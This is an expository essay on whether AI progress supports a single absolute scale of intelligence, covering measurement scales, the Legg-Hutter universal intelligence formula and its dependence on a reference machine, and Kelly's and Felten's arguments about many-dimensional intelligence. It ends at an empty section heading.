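# Does AI progress support a single absolute scale of intelligence?

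## What a single scale of intelligence would be

A single scale of intelligence is a line on which every animal, human and machine mind has one place, with more intelligent minds further along. The idea is common in writing about artificial intelligence (AI). Its best-known picture is a graph in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which runs from small animals through humans up to geniuses, and on towards machines far beyond them. In a TED talk, in an excerpt posted by CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, Bostrom described AI moving along the same line from "zero intelligence" to the level of a mouse after many years of hard work, then to that of a chimpanzee, then to that of a "village idiot", and moments later past the physicist Ed Witten. Critics such as the technology writer Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, deny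 that such a line exists.

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, use the term "linear model" for the idea that one can rank all intelligent beings, at least roughly, along one dimension from less to more intelligent. The model leaves open how quickly AI moves along that dimension, but forecasts of speed depend on it, because plotting intelligence against time requires a single measure of intelligence. In the usual equation for AI systems that build better AI systems, the growth of a quantity A depends on how large A already is. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds it remarkably unclear what A should stand for, since even people who agree that intelligence is real disagree about what it is. Much of the recent modelling avoids this problem by letting A stand for computational efficiency instead.

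### Four claims in one picture

Talk of an absolute scale runs together four claims:

1. One ranking: of any two intelligences, one is ahead or they are level.
2. Equal units: equal steps on the scale mean equal amounts of intelligence, wherever on the scale they fall.
3. A true zero: the bottom of the scale means no intelligence at all, so that "twice as intelligent" has a meaning.
4. Independence: the result does not depend on the group tested or on the tests chosen.

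Bostrom's few sentences already contain most of the parts of a single scale. They put the mouse below the chimpanzee, which is a claim about order, and the village idiot very near Witten, which is a claim about distance. They also start the machine at zero. Someone can accept the order but reject the distance and the zero point.

In the essay *My Childhood Role Model*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky recounts a dispute about distances on a scale of intelligence. He used to draw a line with mouse, chimpanzee, village idiot and Einstein near its left end, the last two almost touching, and a long empty stretch to their right. At the 2006 Singularity Summit, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter looked at the drawing and said that Einstein should be far off to the right. Both accepted that Einstein came after the village idiot, but that order could not settle their disagreement about the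 size of the gap. Yudkowsky argued that the gap was small because Einstein and the village idiot have nearly the same brain design, while the chimpanzee's is much further away. But a small change to a design can have a large effect on what it does, so his argument gives a distance between brains without giving a unit of intelligence.

### Order, distance and zero

The theory of measurement has names for these differences. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to report on whether human sensation could be measured. After years of debate its members still disagreed, mainly about what "measurement" meant. The psychologist Stevens (1946) replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in which changes to the numbers preserve the information they record.

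An ordinal scale gives only the order of things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of the Mohs scale, which numbers minerals from 1 (softest) to 10 (hardest). The difference in hardness between 3 and 4 need not equal the difference between 8 and 9. Squaring every number on the scale would lose no information, because the minerals would stay in the same order.

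On an interval scale, differences are also meaningful, but ratios are not. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the rise from 20 to 30, and each is a rise of 18 degrees in Fahrenheit. But an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30, because the Celsius zero marks the freezing point of water, not an absence of heat. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6.

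A ratio scale has a zero that isn't arbitrary. The Kelvin scale starts at the lowest possible temperature. On it, the two objects are at about 333 and 303, so the warmer one is about 10% hotter. Changing the size of the unit would not change that ratio.

A single ranking would put intelligence on an ordinal scale. Equal units would make it an interval scale, and adding a true zero would make it a ratio scale. The difference matters for claims about progress. Suppose one measure gives five successive AI systems the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and another gives them 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Both put the systems in the same order, but intelligence doubles with each system on the first measure and rises by a constant amount on the second, which is the base-2 logarithm of the first. If only the order has been established, there is no fact about which description is right.

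Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal, and thought that psychologists used them as approximations to interval scales. He saw no need to say what zero intelligence would mean, because the amount of a human attribute that psychologists measure is usually large compared with the differences between people, much as everyday temperatures all lie far above absolute zero. That reasoning is sensible for a test taken only by people, but it does not carry over to Bostrom's line, which follows a machine upwards from no intelligence and therefore needs a defined zero.

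The history of temperature measurement also gives defenders of a single scale some support. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that people built temperature scales from familiar reference points, the freezing and boiling of water, and argues that nothing in principle prevents the same approach for cognitive capabilities in natural and artificial systems. But two fixed points do not divide the interval between them into equal steps. Stevens notes that thermometry relied on equal volumes of expansion to do this. A scale of intelligence would need a counterpart to the expanding fluid, and some reason to think that equal changes in it correspond to equal differences in intelligence.

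### What "absolute" means

People often call Kelvin an absolute scale because of its zero, but measurement theorists use the word more narrowly. *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) gives counting as its example of an absolute scale. If there are seven people in a room, no choice of unit or starting point changes that number. Saying that Stendhal weighed 150, however, has no clear meaning without a unit. Saying that he weighed 1.42 times as much as Jane Austen means the same in pounds and kilograms. By this standard, mass and temperature in kelvins are measured on ratio scales rather than absolute ones, because the size of the unit is a choice.

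An absolute scale of intelligence would have an order, unit and zero that stay the same whichever minds and tests are compared. Counting the tasks a system solves, as tests of AI often do, can fall well short of providing such a scale. The systems at the centre of current debate are mostly language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then answer questions, write software and carry out other tasks. Researchers compare them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The score is typically the fraction of the tasks that a model solves.

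A score can have a unit and a true zero and still depend on the choice of test. If a model solves 60 tasks out of 100, its score is a count, which makes it absolute in the strict sense of Suppes and Zinnes. Zero means no tasks solved, and 60 is twice 30. But if half the tasks were replaced with harder ones, the same model might solve only 35.

An IQ score measures where a person stands relative to a reference group of other people, so the same answers would earn a different IQ if the group were different. A machine's IQ score would also depend on the group.

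The example also shows why it can be hard to tell what type of scale a number belongs to. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) object to textbooks and software that use Stevens's categories to forbid certain statistics. They argue that real data fit the categories badly, and give percentages, which have a limit at both ends, as one example. They also draw on older critics who held that the meaning of an analysis depends on the question it is meant to answer. This point helps in interpreting a benchmark score, which supports ratios as a count of the tasks a model solved but may support only an order as a measure of the ability behind the answers. A score of zero may only mean that every task was too hard, and a perfect score that every task was too easy.

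Some researchers nevertheless aim at all four claims together. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) argues that a test becomes circular, or soon too easy, if its difficulty is based on how humans or current AI systems perform. The proposed test asks a system to continue sequences, and calculates the difficulty of each item from the item itself. Roughly, difficulty is the length in bits of the shortest instruction that yields the right continuation, plus a term for the computing steps needed to carry it out. Each further bit doubles the effort of searching for the answer. The first trial scored the abilities of twelve language models on a scale from zero to infinity, which Hernández-Orallo presents as a ratio scale. The scale does not refer to any population of test-takers, but it does depend on the particular language model used to measure the length of instructions in bits,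 and a different model could give different numbers.

### When one system is ahead of another

A scale's units and zero point matter only if there is a ranking to attach them to. The ranking of two systems is beyond dispute when one dominates the other, meaning that it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. Suppose that three systems take two tests. X scores 80 and 70, Y scores 60 and 50, and Z scores 50 and 90. X dominates Y, so it ranks above Y whichever test matters more, but neither X nor Y dominates Z.

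X scores higher on the first test and Z on the second. To rank them, someone has to choose a weight for each test and average the scores. If the first test has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, X averages 70 + 10w and Z averages 90 − 40w. Both average 74 when w is 0.4, and X leads only when w is higher.

| Weight of the first test | X | Y | Z | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 72 | 52 | 82 | Z, X, Y |
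| 0.4 | 74 | 54 | 74 | X and Z level, then Y |
| 0.5 | 75 | 55 | 70 | X, Z, Y |
| 0.9 | 79 | 59 | 54 | X, Y, Z |

Y trails X in every row, while Z moves from first place to last. Any single number for an AI model depends on some choice of how much each test counts relative to the others. This includes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI fits from models' scores on many benchmarks.

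Equal weights are neutral only if a point on one test is worth the same as a point on the other. Suppose an examiner re-marks the second test more severely in the middle of the range, so that scores of 50, 70 and 90 become 50, 55 and 90. The order on that test is unchanged, but X's average falls from 75 to 67.5 while Z's stays at 70, so Z takes the lead. X continues to dominate Y under this or any other re-marking that keeps the order on each test. Ranking by averages therefore still assumes some equality of units.

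Counting wins instead of points does not solve the problem, because the wins can form a circle. Suppose AI systems P, Q and R take three tests and finish in the order P, Q, R on the first, Q, R, P on the second and R, P, Q on the third. Then P beats Q on two of the three tests, Q beats R on two, and R beats P on two. This violates a general condition that Perrier (2025) states in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*. Numbers can represent capability only if the relation "is at least as capable as" among AI systems has the same structure as "greater than or equal to" among numbers. That structure includes transitivity, which means that if P is at least as capable as Q, and Q as R, then P must be at least as capable as R.

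Those who believe in a single ranking have two ways to deal with cases like X and Z. They can argue that one weighting is the correct one for intelligence as such. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think this hopeless, because for any weighting there will be another, about equally plausible, that gives a very different result. Or they can argue that such cases are rare among real systems, so that almost any reasonable weights produce almost the same order. This second defence is an empirical claim, and the record of AI systems can bear on it. If one system beat another on many tests, luck would be an unlikely explanation. If a coin toss decided the winner of each of ten unrelated tests, the same system would win all ten only once in 512 trials on average.

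Some well-known predictions don't require a full scale. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, which comes close to dominance over humans. People could rank such a system above themselves without a unit or a zero, and under almost any weighting of the domains. A human would rank higher only if the weighting heavily favored the few domains where humans still did better. But saying that the system was a thousand times more intelligent than Einstein would require a ratio scale.

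### How future systems could follow the line or leave it

If the single-ranking claim holds for AI, new systems will move up one shared order. A system that leads in mathematics will also tend to lead in law, planning and reading images, and changing how much each ability counts will seldom change the ranking. Machines need not resemble people for the claim to hold. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the linear model but grant that, under it, a machine could reach an overall human level with quite different strengths and weaknesses, as hikers can pass the three-quarter mark of a mountain by different paths.

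AI would be evidence against a single scale of intelligence if systems ranked differently on different kinds of task and the difference persisted. A single reversal in the order of two systems proves little, since it may come from a small number of questions or from one company updating its model a few months before another. A reversal is much harder to dismiss if it persists through new versions of both systems and new tests of the same abilities.

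Rapid improvement on every test does not settle whether there is a single scale of intelligence. Suppose that the successor to X scores 90 and 80, and the successor to Z scores 60 and 98. Each scores higher on both tests than the system it replaces, but the two tests still rank the new systems in opposite orders. The new X leads overall only if the first test has more than 0.375 of the weight, almost the same threshold as before. If the successor to Z had scored 92 and 95 instead, it would have beaten the new X on both tests, and the tests would have ranked the two systems the same way.

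The gap could also close because the tests were too easy for both successors. If both scored 100 on both tests, they would tie under any weights, even if their abilities still differed. Researchers would then have to write harder tests of the same two kinds to see whether the old split came back.

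## Formulas meant to rank every possible agent

A formula can avoid hand-picked tests and weights by including every possible test and taking the weights from a general principle. Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed the best-known formula of this kind in *Universal Intelligence*. They wanted it to cover people, dogs, flies and computer programs. They also wanted an absolute measure, because a score relative to other machines would shift with every advance in technology. They started from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and expressed each part of it mathematically.

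### Agents, environments and rewards

In this framework an agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them. After each action the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Legg and Hutter used rewards because nobody can explain a task in words to a dog or an arbitrary program, but either may learn it from rewards.

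One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. One head comes up half the time, and zero heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time. An agent that always guesses one is therefore right in half the rounds, while an agent that picks among the three answers at random is right in a third. If the coins were biased, a more intelligent agent would notice and change its guess.

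The value V of an agent in an environment is the total reward it can expect there. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. If a player who is always right collects exactly 1 in the coin game, V is 0.5 for the agent that always says "one" and about 0.33 for the random agent.

The formula covers every environment that a computer program could simulate. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight. They measure simplicity with Kolmogorov complexity, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a thing. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K, because a short program can print zeros in a loop. A string of a trillion random digits almost certainly has a high K, because no program much shorter than the string will print it.

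An environment with complexity K gets a weight of 2^(−K). The universal intelligence of an agent is the sum, over all the environments, of weight times value:

Universal intelligence = Σ 2^(−K) × V

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so one that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. In *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), the mathematician Samuel Alexander objects that the few environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine nearly the whole score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

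Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 next, but an intelligence test would mark 58 as wrong. To reward this way of reasoning, a test has to contain more simple worlds than complicated ones. An environment's complexity is different from its difficulty. An environment with very intricate observations that gives full reward whatever the agent does is complex, but any agent can succeed in it.

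The formula ranks some simple agents sensibly. An agent that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards beats one that acts at random, because most environments have some regularity to exploit. An agent that also remembers the previous round does better still, since it can learn to alternate between two actions. Looking two rewards ahead helps in a playground game where resting at the foot of a slide gives a small reward at once, while climbing gives none until the slide down. Climbing and then sliding earns more than five times as much as resting twice. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it fails at nearly everything except chess. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that no computer could run, scores highest. It considers every computable environment consistent with what it has observed, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the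 action with the highest expected reward.

### A case with three environments

Suppose that there were only three environments, Coin, Slide and Maze, and that their shortest programs were 1, 2 and 3 bits long. Their weights would be 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Two agents, A and B, obtain these values:

| Environment | Weight | Value for A | Value for B | Weight on another machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
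| Coin | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.125 |
| Slide | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| Maze | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

A scores 0.45 + 0.075 + 0.025 = 0.55, and B scores 0.2 + 0.225 + 0.1 = 0.525. A is ahead, although B does much better in two of the three environments.

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so Legg and Hutter's definition needs a reference machine. This machine must be universal, meaning that it can run any computation that any other computer can. The shortest program for the same environment can still differ between universal machines. If another machine needs 3 bits for Coin and only 1 for Maze, those two environments exchange weights. A then scores 0.2875 and B scores 0.675, which puts B far ahead even though neither agent has changed.

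### How much the machine can change

For Kolmogorov complexity, this problem has a well-known limit. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translating program, so the complexities of an object on two machines differ by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the object. A difference of a few hundred bits hardly matters for a file of a million bits. But Legg and Hutter's formula uses the number of bits as an exponent, so a difference of c bits can multiply a weight by 2^c, and a difference of only two bits was enough to swap the weights of Coin and Maze.

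Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed that a universal machine can be designed to favor any chosen environment. His machine runs that environment when it reads the one-bit program "1". It does nothing useful with programs that begin with one to n zeros followed by a 1. If it reads n + 1 zeros, it runs whatever follows as an ordinary program. The machine is therefore still universal, but the chosen environment has a weight of 1/2 and all the others together have less than 2^(−n). With n set to 10, an agent's score is half its value in the chosen environment, plus less than 0.001. If that environment were chess, Deep Blue would score near the top of the scale.

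Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, turned the same kind of argument against AIXI, the agent that is supposed to have the highest possible score. They construct an environment that gives no reward forever if the agent takes the first action AIXI would choose, and full reward forever if it takes any other. On a universal machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight, AIXI scores close to 0 and some other agents score close to 1. They also prove that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, comes arbitrarily close to the top score on some universal machine. Hutter co-authored the formula, and he and Leike conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

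Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates another across all computable environments, so dominance cannot rank agents without weights. Take two agents that act differently at some point. There is an environment that leads both to that point, then gives the full reward forever for one agent's action and nothing for any other action. A second environment does the same for the other agent's action. Each agent therefore outscores the other in one of these environments. The environments are contrived to favor one agent, but a measure that covers every computable environment has to include them, and only their weights can make them unimportant.

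Fixing the machine would rank every pair of agents, but the scale would still lack a true zero. Some environments give every agent the full reward, so no agent scores 0. A version of AIXI that tries to minimize its reward gets the lowest score, and this takes as much skill as maximizing it. An agent that acts at random would score 0.5 under a suitably symmetrical choice of machine. The scale can also have large gaps. On one of Leike and Hutter's machines, no agent scores between 0.001 and 0.999, because the first action almost entirely determines the score.

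### What happens without a preference for simplicity

Equal weights, which might seem fairer than a preference for simple environments, can leave a measure unable to rank agents. The no-free-lunch theorem of David Wolpert and William Macready states that all optimization algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all finite problems. Hibbard proved a similar result for a finite version of Legg and Hutter's measure. In his version, environments are machines with a fixed number of internal states, all machines of the same size have the same weight, and no machine ever returns to a state it has left.

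Under these conditions every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards. If the possible rewards are 0 and 1, a highly capable agent scores 0.5, and so does one that acts at random. For any environment that gives a reward of 1 for a certain action in a certain state, the collection contains another that is identical except that the reward there is 0. The agent reaches that state at most once and has no earlier evidence of which environment it is in, so its gains in one cancel its losses in the other.

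Hibbard argues that the real universe also never repeats a state exactly, because some irreversible process is always under way. People can still learn from experience because new situations resemble old ones. An intelligence measure therefore has to favor environments in which past experience helps predict the future, and how it favors them determines which agents rank highest.

Legg and Hutter reply that no-free-lunch theorems don't apply to their formula because it does not weight environments equally. That is correct for the usual theorems, but the formula could still give all agents the same score. Leike and Hutter constructed a universal machine on which this happens for agents that care about only a fixed number of steps. Every program on it starts with a string of bits that scrambles the agent's actions, and all such strings are equally likely. Averaged over the strings, every action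 has the same consequences. The machine is odd because its shortest program is longer than the agents' lifetime, but it satisfies the definition of a universal machine.

### Replies to the objection

In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) defend the preference for simplicity, arguing that a single universal bias can let an algorithm succeed in all the interesting problem domains because interesting problems have some structure. This is a good reason to reject equal weights, which mostly produce problems with nothing to learn. It does not help us choose between two machines, like those in the toy case, that both favor structure but disagree about which structures are simple.

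*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Hibbard points out a gap in that appeal. A shorter program is better when it serves as an agent's explanation, but in the intelligence formula the program is a question put to the agent. Longer programs pose harder questions, so one could argue that they should count for more. However, with infinitely many environments and a finite total weight, the weights must eventually shrink towards zero whatever the tester prefers.

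Legg and Hutter accepted in 2007 that the relative intelligence of two agents can change with the choice of reference machine. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. But it is hard to say which machines are simple without already having one to judge them by. Markus Müller tried to do this by comparing how long a program each universal machine needs to imitate each of the others and looking for a stable distribution over machines, but no such distribution exists.

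One could also require that the machine and some standard machine can imitate each other with short programs, though someone would still have to pick the standard. Leike and Hutter found that this requirement would not be very restrictive. One of their biased machines makes AIXI copy any chosen agent as long as that agent's prospects do not fall below a small threshold. With the threshold at one in a thousand, this machine needs only about 10 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. Imitation in the other direction takes a longer program, but if the chosen agent is simple, the extra length is mainly what it takes to describe the ordinary machine.

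These proofs use machines that nobody would build for any other purpose, so they don't show how much the choice of reference machine matters among machines people would actually use. Recent data from Hernández-Orallo bear on this, although they come from a sequence-continuation test rather than the Legg-Hutter sum. He measured the difficulty of the sequences with three language models as reference machines, then ranked the same twelve AI models under each. The three rankings were nearly identical, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, where 1 means the same order. But the size of the unit changed. Measured abilities were about 1.46 times as large with the smallest reference model, Qwen3-8B, as with the larger Qwen3-14B, because the weaker model needed more bits to describe the same items.

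This supports Legg and Hutter's expectation, but only for machines that resemble one another. All three reference models learned from human text, and two belong to the same family. The twelve models under test also ranged from very small ones to some of the strongest available, so almost any sensible test would rank them in roughly the same order. The choice of reference model mattered more near the top. With Qwen3-14B as the reference, the fitted curves put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about 9 bits ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. With Phi-4-reasoning as the reference, the two were within about 1 bit of each other. Each comparison used only a few dozen items, so chance could account for much of the difference.

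### Other ways to compare all agents

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, tried to turn the Legg-Hutter idea into a usable test. Their "anytime" test adapts to the agent, presenting more complex environments when the agent does well. A tester can stop it at any moment and get an estimate, which improves with more time. They replace Kolmogorov complexity with a computable version and give complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter do. The environments must react quickly to what the agent does, so that a short session is informative, and they must be balanced, so that acting at random earns an expected score of zero.

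The balance condition gives the scale a meaningful zero, at which an agent does no better than chance. But the test adapts to the agent, so strong and weak agents face different environments, and their scores are comparable only if the complexity measure puts those environments on a common scale. Its authors claim that the test measures general intelligence on the condition that the universal machine is unbiased, so the test still has the problem of choosing one.

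Alexander compares agents two at a time instead of giving each one a score. In his scheme the environments act as voters, and each votes for whichever agent earns more reward in it. Simple majority voting can produce a cycle, as it did with the systems P, Q and R. Alexander prevents this with an ultrafilter, a rule that determines which groups of voters are large enough to win. Either a group or the group of all remaining voters wins, but never both. Adding voters to a winning group leaves it winning, and the voters common to two winning groups also form a winning group.

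The last condition rules out circular rankings. If P is at least level with Q in one winning group of environments, and Q with R in another, then P is at least level with R in every environment that belongs to both, and those environments also form a winning group. Any two agents therefore have a definite order. With finitely many environments, though, the only rules that satisfy all the conditions are dictatorships, in which one environment decides every comparison. With infinitely many, there are rules without a dictator, but mathematicians can prove only that they exist and cannot write one down. Different ultrafilters can also rank the same two agents differently, so this approach replaces the choice of machine with a choice of ultrafilter.

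Alexander has also argued that real numbers are unsuitable for measuring some agents. Enough steps of any fixed size will pass any given real number. Suppose we rate game-playing programs by the opponents they can beat, and rate opponents by how fast their running time grows as the game goes on. One program beats all opponents whose running time grows no faster than n², the next beats all those up to n³, then n⁴, and so on without end. A program that beats all opponents up to 2ⁿ ranks above all of them. If each step from one power to the next adds at least one point, no real number is high enough to be this last program's score.

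The argument is stronger against equal units than against a single ranking. Real numbers can keep these programs in order, with scores of 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, and 1 for the program at the end, but the steps between scores shrink, so they aren't equal units. Ranking by growth rate can also fail, because one function may be larger for even numbers and another for odd ones, so that neither grows faster.

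The computer scientist David Gamez objects to basing a measure of intelligence on goals and rewards, and proposes measuring how well a system predicts instead. He offers the result as a ratio scale for humans, animals and AI systems, and his first experiments tracked the changing score of an agent in a maze. A system can predict without having a goal, and a system that predicts nothing correctly is a natural candidate for zero. But a ratio scale also needs a rule for adding up predictions about different things. A language model may predict the next word of a legal contract far better than a rat does, while the rat is better at predicting where a corridor leads. To say that one is three times as intelligent as the other, someone has to decide how much weight to give each kind of prediction.

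The table compares these proposals with the four claims that make up an absolute scale. In all of the proposals, an agent's result does not depend on how other agents perform, so the last column covers only the choice of tests.

| Proposal | One ranking | Equal units | True zero | Independent of the choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter's formula | Yes, once the machine is fixed | Units of expected reward only | No | No, depends on the machine |
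| The anytime test | Yes, once the machine is fixed | Only if complexity has equal units | Yes, acting at random | No, depends on the machine |
| Alexander's comparators | Yes, once the ultrafilter is fixed | No | No | No, depends on the ultrafilter |
| Gamez's measure | Yes, given a rule for adding predictions | Claimed | Claimed | No, depends on what the system has to predict |

### Why no leading AI system has a score

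No published work up to late 2026 appears to give a Legg-Hutter score for a frontier AI system (one of the most capable of its time), or to rank such systems by the anytime test, Alexander's comparators or Gamez's measure. One obstacle to using the Legg-Hutter formula is that no program can calculate K in general. To be sure that a program is the shortest one for an environment, we would have to know what every shorter program does. Some of those never stop running, and no general method exists for telling which. A researcher can find a short program but usually cannot prove that no shorter one exists.

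Legg and Hutter suggested approximating the measure by sampling environments at random, or by working through them from the shortest program upwards, with a measure of complexity that also counts running time and is therefore computable. Legg and Joel Veness later built a test of this kind and applied it to small learning programs. It might not be very informative for frontier systems. Most of the weight would fall on very simple environments, which the strongest systems presumably all handle well, and they would differ on the many complex environments that carry very little weight. Their ranking could then depend on small differences in weight, and so on the choice of reference machine.

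Recent papers on AI have mostly used the formula as an ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls it a "hypothetical measure" and uses it to describe a continuum from human-level AI through superintelligence to AIXI. It gives this continuum as a reason not to define the thresholds precisely. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a paper on the energy use of intelligent systems, calls the formula practically uncomputable and replaces the infinite sum with a weighted sum over a finite list of tasks. This sum can be calculated, but someone has to choose the tasks and weights.

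The closest attempts with real systems apply the same mathematics to a much narrower kind of task. *SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can continue sequences and write formulas or programs that generate them. It estimates the sequences' complexity from the output of a very large set of small programs. *SuperARC* reports that newer versions of language models often did worse than older ones, and that the models tended to reproduce a complicated sequence instead of finding a rule for it. Hernández-Orallo objects that most of the sequences are binary and that the test doesn't check whether a different continuation would be equally reasonable.

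His own test does make that check, and it avoids the heavy weighting of simple items. A model's ability is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time, so solving a thousand easy items does not raise it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, with Qwen3-14B as the reference, the fitted success rate fell from two thirds at a difficulty of 129 bits to one third at 190. But the model only has to continue a sequence it cannot influence. Legg and Hutter made this criticism of Hernández-Orallo's original 1990s test, because their definition also covers agents that have to explore, plan and deal with the results of their actions. Hernández-Orallo suggests small interactive games as a possible next step.

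## The argument that intelligence has too many dimensions to rank

Each formula for ranking all possible agents leaves something for a person to choose, such as the reference machine. Some critics think that no choice of this kind could be correct, because intelligence consists of many separate abilities and nothing determines how much each should count. Kelly set out the best-known version of this argument in April 2017, in an essay for the online magazine Backchannel. The essay attacks several beliefs about superhuman AI at once, but its case against ranking comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

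1. Intelligence consists of many different abilities.
2. These abilities vary independently, so a mind that is strong in one can be weak in another.
3. No weighting of the abilities is the correct one.
4. Therefore "smarter than humans" has no meaning.

### Kelly's case for the premises

Kelly supports the first premise with examples from animals. If intelligence were a single quantity, biologists should be able to rank a parrot, an octopus, a blue whale and a gorilla, but they have only separate measures of particular kinds of thinking. Squirrels can remember where they buried thousands of acorns, which people can't do, but they are far worse than people at most other things. Kelly compares the single scale of intelligence to the old picture of evolution as a ladder from fish through reptiles and mammals up to humans. A modern evolutionary tree places both bacteria and humans at the tips,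 with equally long histories.

Almost everyone agrees that there are many abilities, but the examples establish less than Kelly needs. The lack of a measure doesn't prove that there is nothing to measure. The evolutionary tree doesn't help Kelly's case much either, since whales are heavier than squirrels even though both have been evolving for equally long.

Kelly bases the second premise on an engineering rule that every design involves trade-offs, so a general-purpose machine will do each job worse than a machine built for that job. This is a stronger claim than independence, because it implies that strength in one ability tends to come at the expense of others. But Kelly also describes the components of a mind as "co-dependent", and abilities that depend on one another would tend to rise and fall together.

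The third premise relies on a picture of all possible minds in a space. Kelly puts the human mind in a corner of that space, so there is no special reason to use the human mix of abilities as the standard for other minds.

Kelly also predicts that no single machine will do everything better than people. Machines taken together can outrun and outlift anyone, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. This prediction is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. If a machine that did everything better than people appeared, most people would call it smarter than humans and would mean something definite by it.

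### Felten's reply and what it leaves unranked

The computer scientist Ed Felten made a similar objection soon afterwards in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. Felten accepts that intelligence has many dimensions. Playing center field in baseball also takes many skills, including running, throwing and hitting with power, but every major-league center fielder is far better at it than Felten because they beat him in every one of those skills. Ranking by dominance requires no weights, so a ranking can exist even if the third premise is true.

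Felten's argument also leaves many baseball players unranked, such as two professionals when one hits harder and the other throws better. He expects machines to pass people gradually, in one dimension after another, so for quite a while each will be better at some things. During that time, dominance can't determine which is more intelligent.

A reader commenting on Felten's post adds that everyone roughly knows which skills make a good center fielder, but there is no agreed list of the skills that make up intelligence. The list matters because dividing an ability into finer parts gives people and machines more chances to be ahead at something. A machine might beat people at interpreting images overall and still lose to them at reading clocks.

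How often one system dominates another depends on Kelly's second premise. Suppose ten abilities vary independently within each generation of AI systems, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1. The chance that one of two systems from the same generation leads the other on all ten is 1 in 512, the same as the chance that ten coin tosses all land the same way. If the next generation averages one standard deviation higher on every ability, a random new system leads a random old one on all ten about 6% of the time. An advantage of three standard deviations raises that to 84%, but with a hundred abilities instead of ten, it drops to 18%.

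Kelly and Felten could therefore both be partly right. If abilities are independent within a generation, a large advance can still put new systems clearly above old ones, while systems from the same generation have no clear ranking among themselves. The more separate abilities there are, the larger the advance has to be.

### Specialists and generalists

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, includes a comparison that bears on Kelly's claim about trade-offs. It compares LAMA, a program that only searches for plans, with GPT-5, a general-purpose language model OpenAI released in 2025. Both attempted 45 planning tasks in each of eight domains, such as stacking blocks or moving goods between places. GPT-5 also attempted the tasks with their descriptions scrambled to hide what they were about.

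| Domain | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, descriptions scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack | 18 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic | 45 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers | 34 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner | 15 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport | 33 | 27 | 21 |
| Total | 204 | 205 | 152 |

LAMA, the specialist, doesn't beat GPT-5 in every planning domain, though a strict trade-off would require it to. GPT-5 can also write essays and software, which LAMA can't. But it is hard to name an overall winner even within planning. GPT-5 solved one more task in total, while LAMA led in five domains to GPT-5's two and was well ahead when the descriptions were scrambled.

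Trade-offs also matter less if a general system can use specialized ones. A system that ran both programs on every task and kept whichever plan worked would solve at least 254 tasks and do at least as well as either program in all eight domains. It would need more computation, and Kelly insists that real minds have limited time and memory. But he also expects future AI to combine many modes of thinking, and such a combination can rank above each of its parts.

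### Whether human intelligence is general

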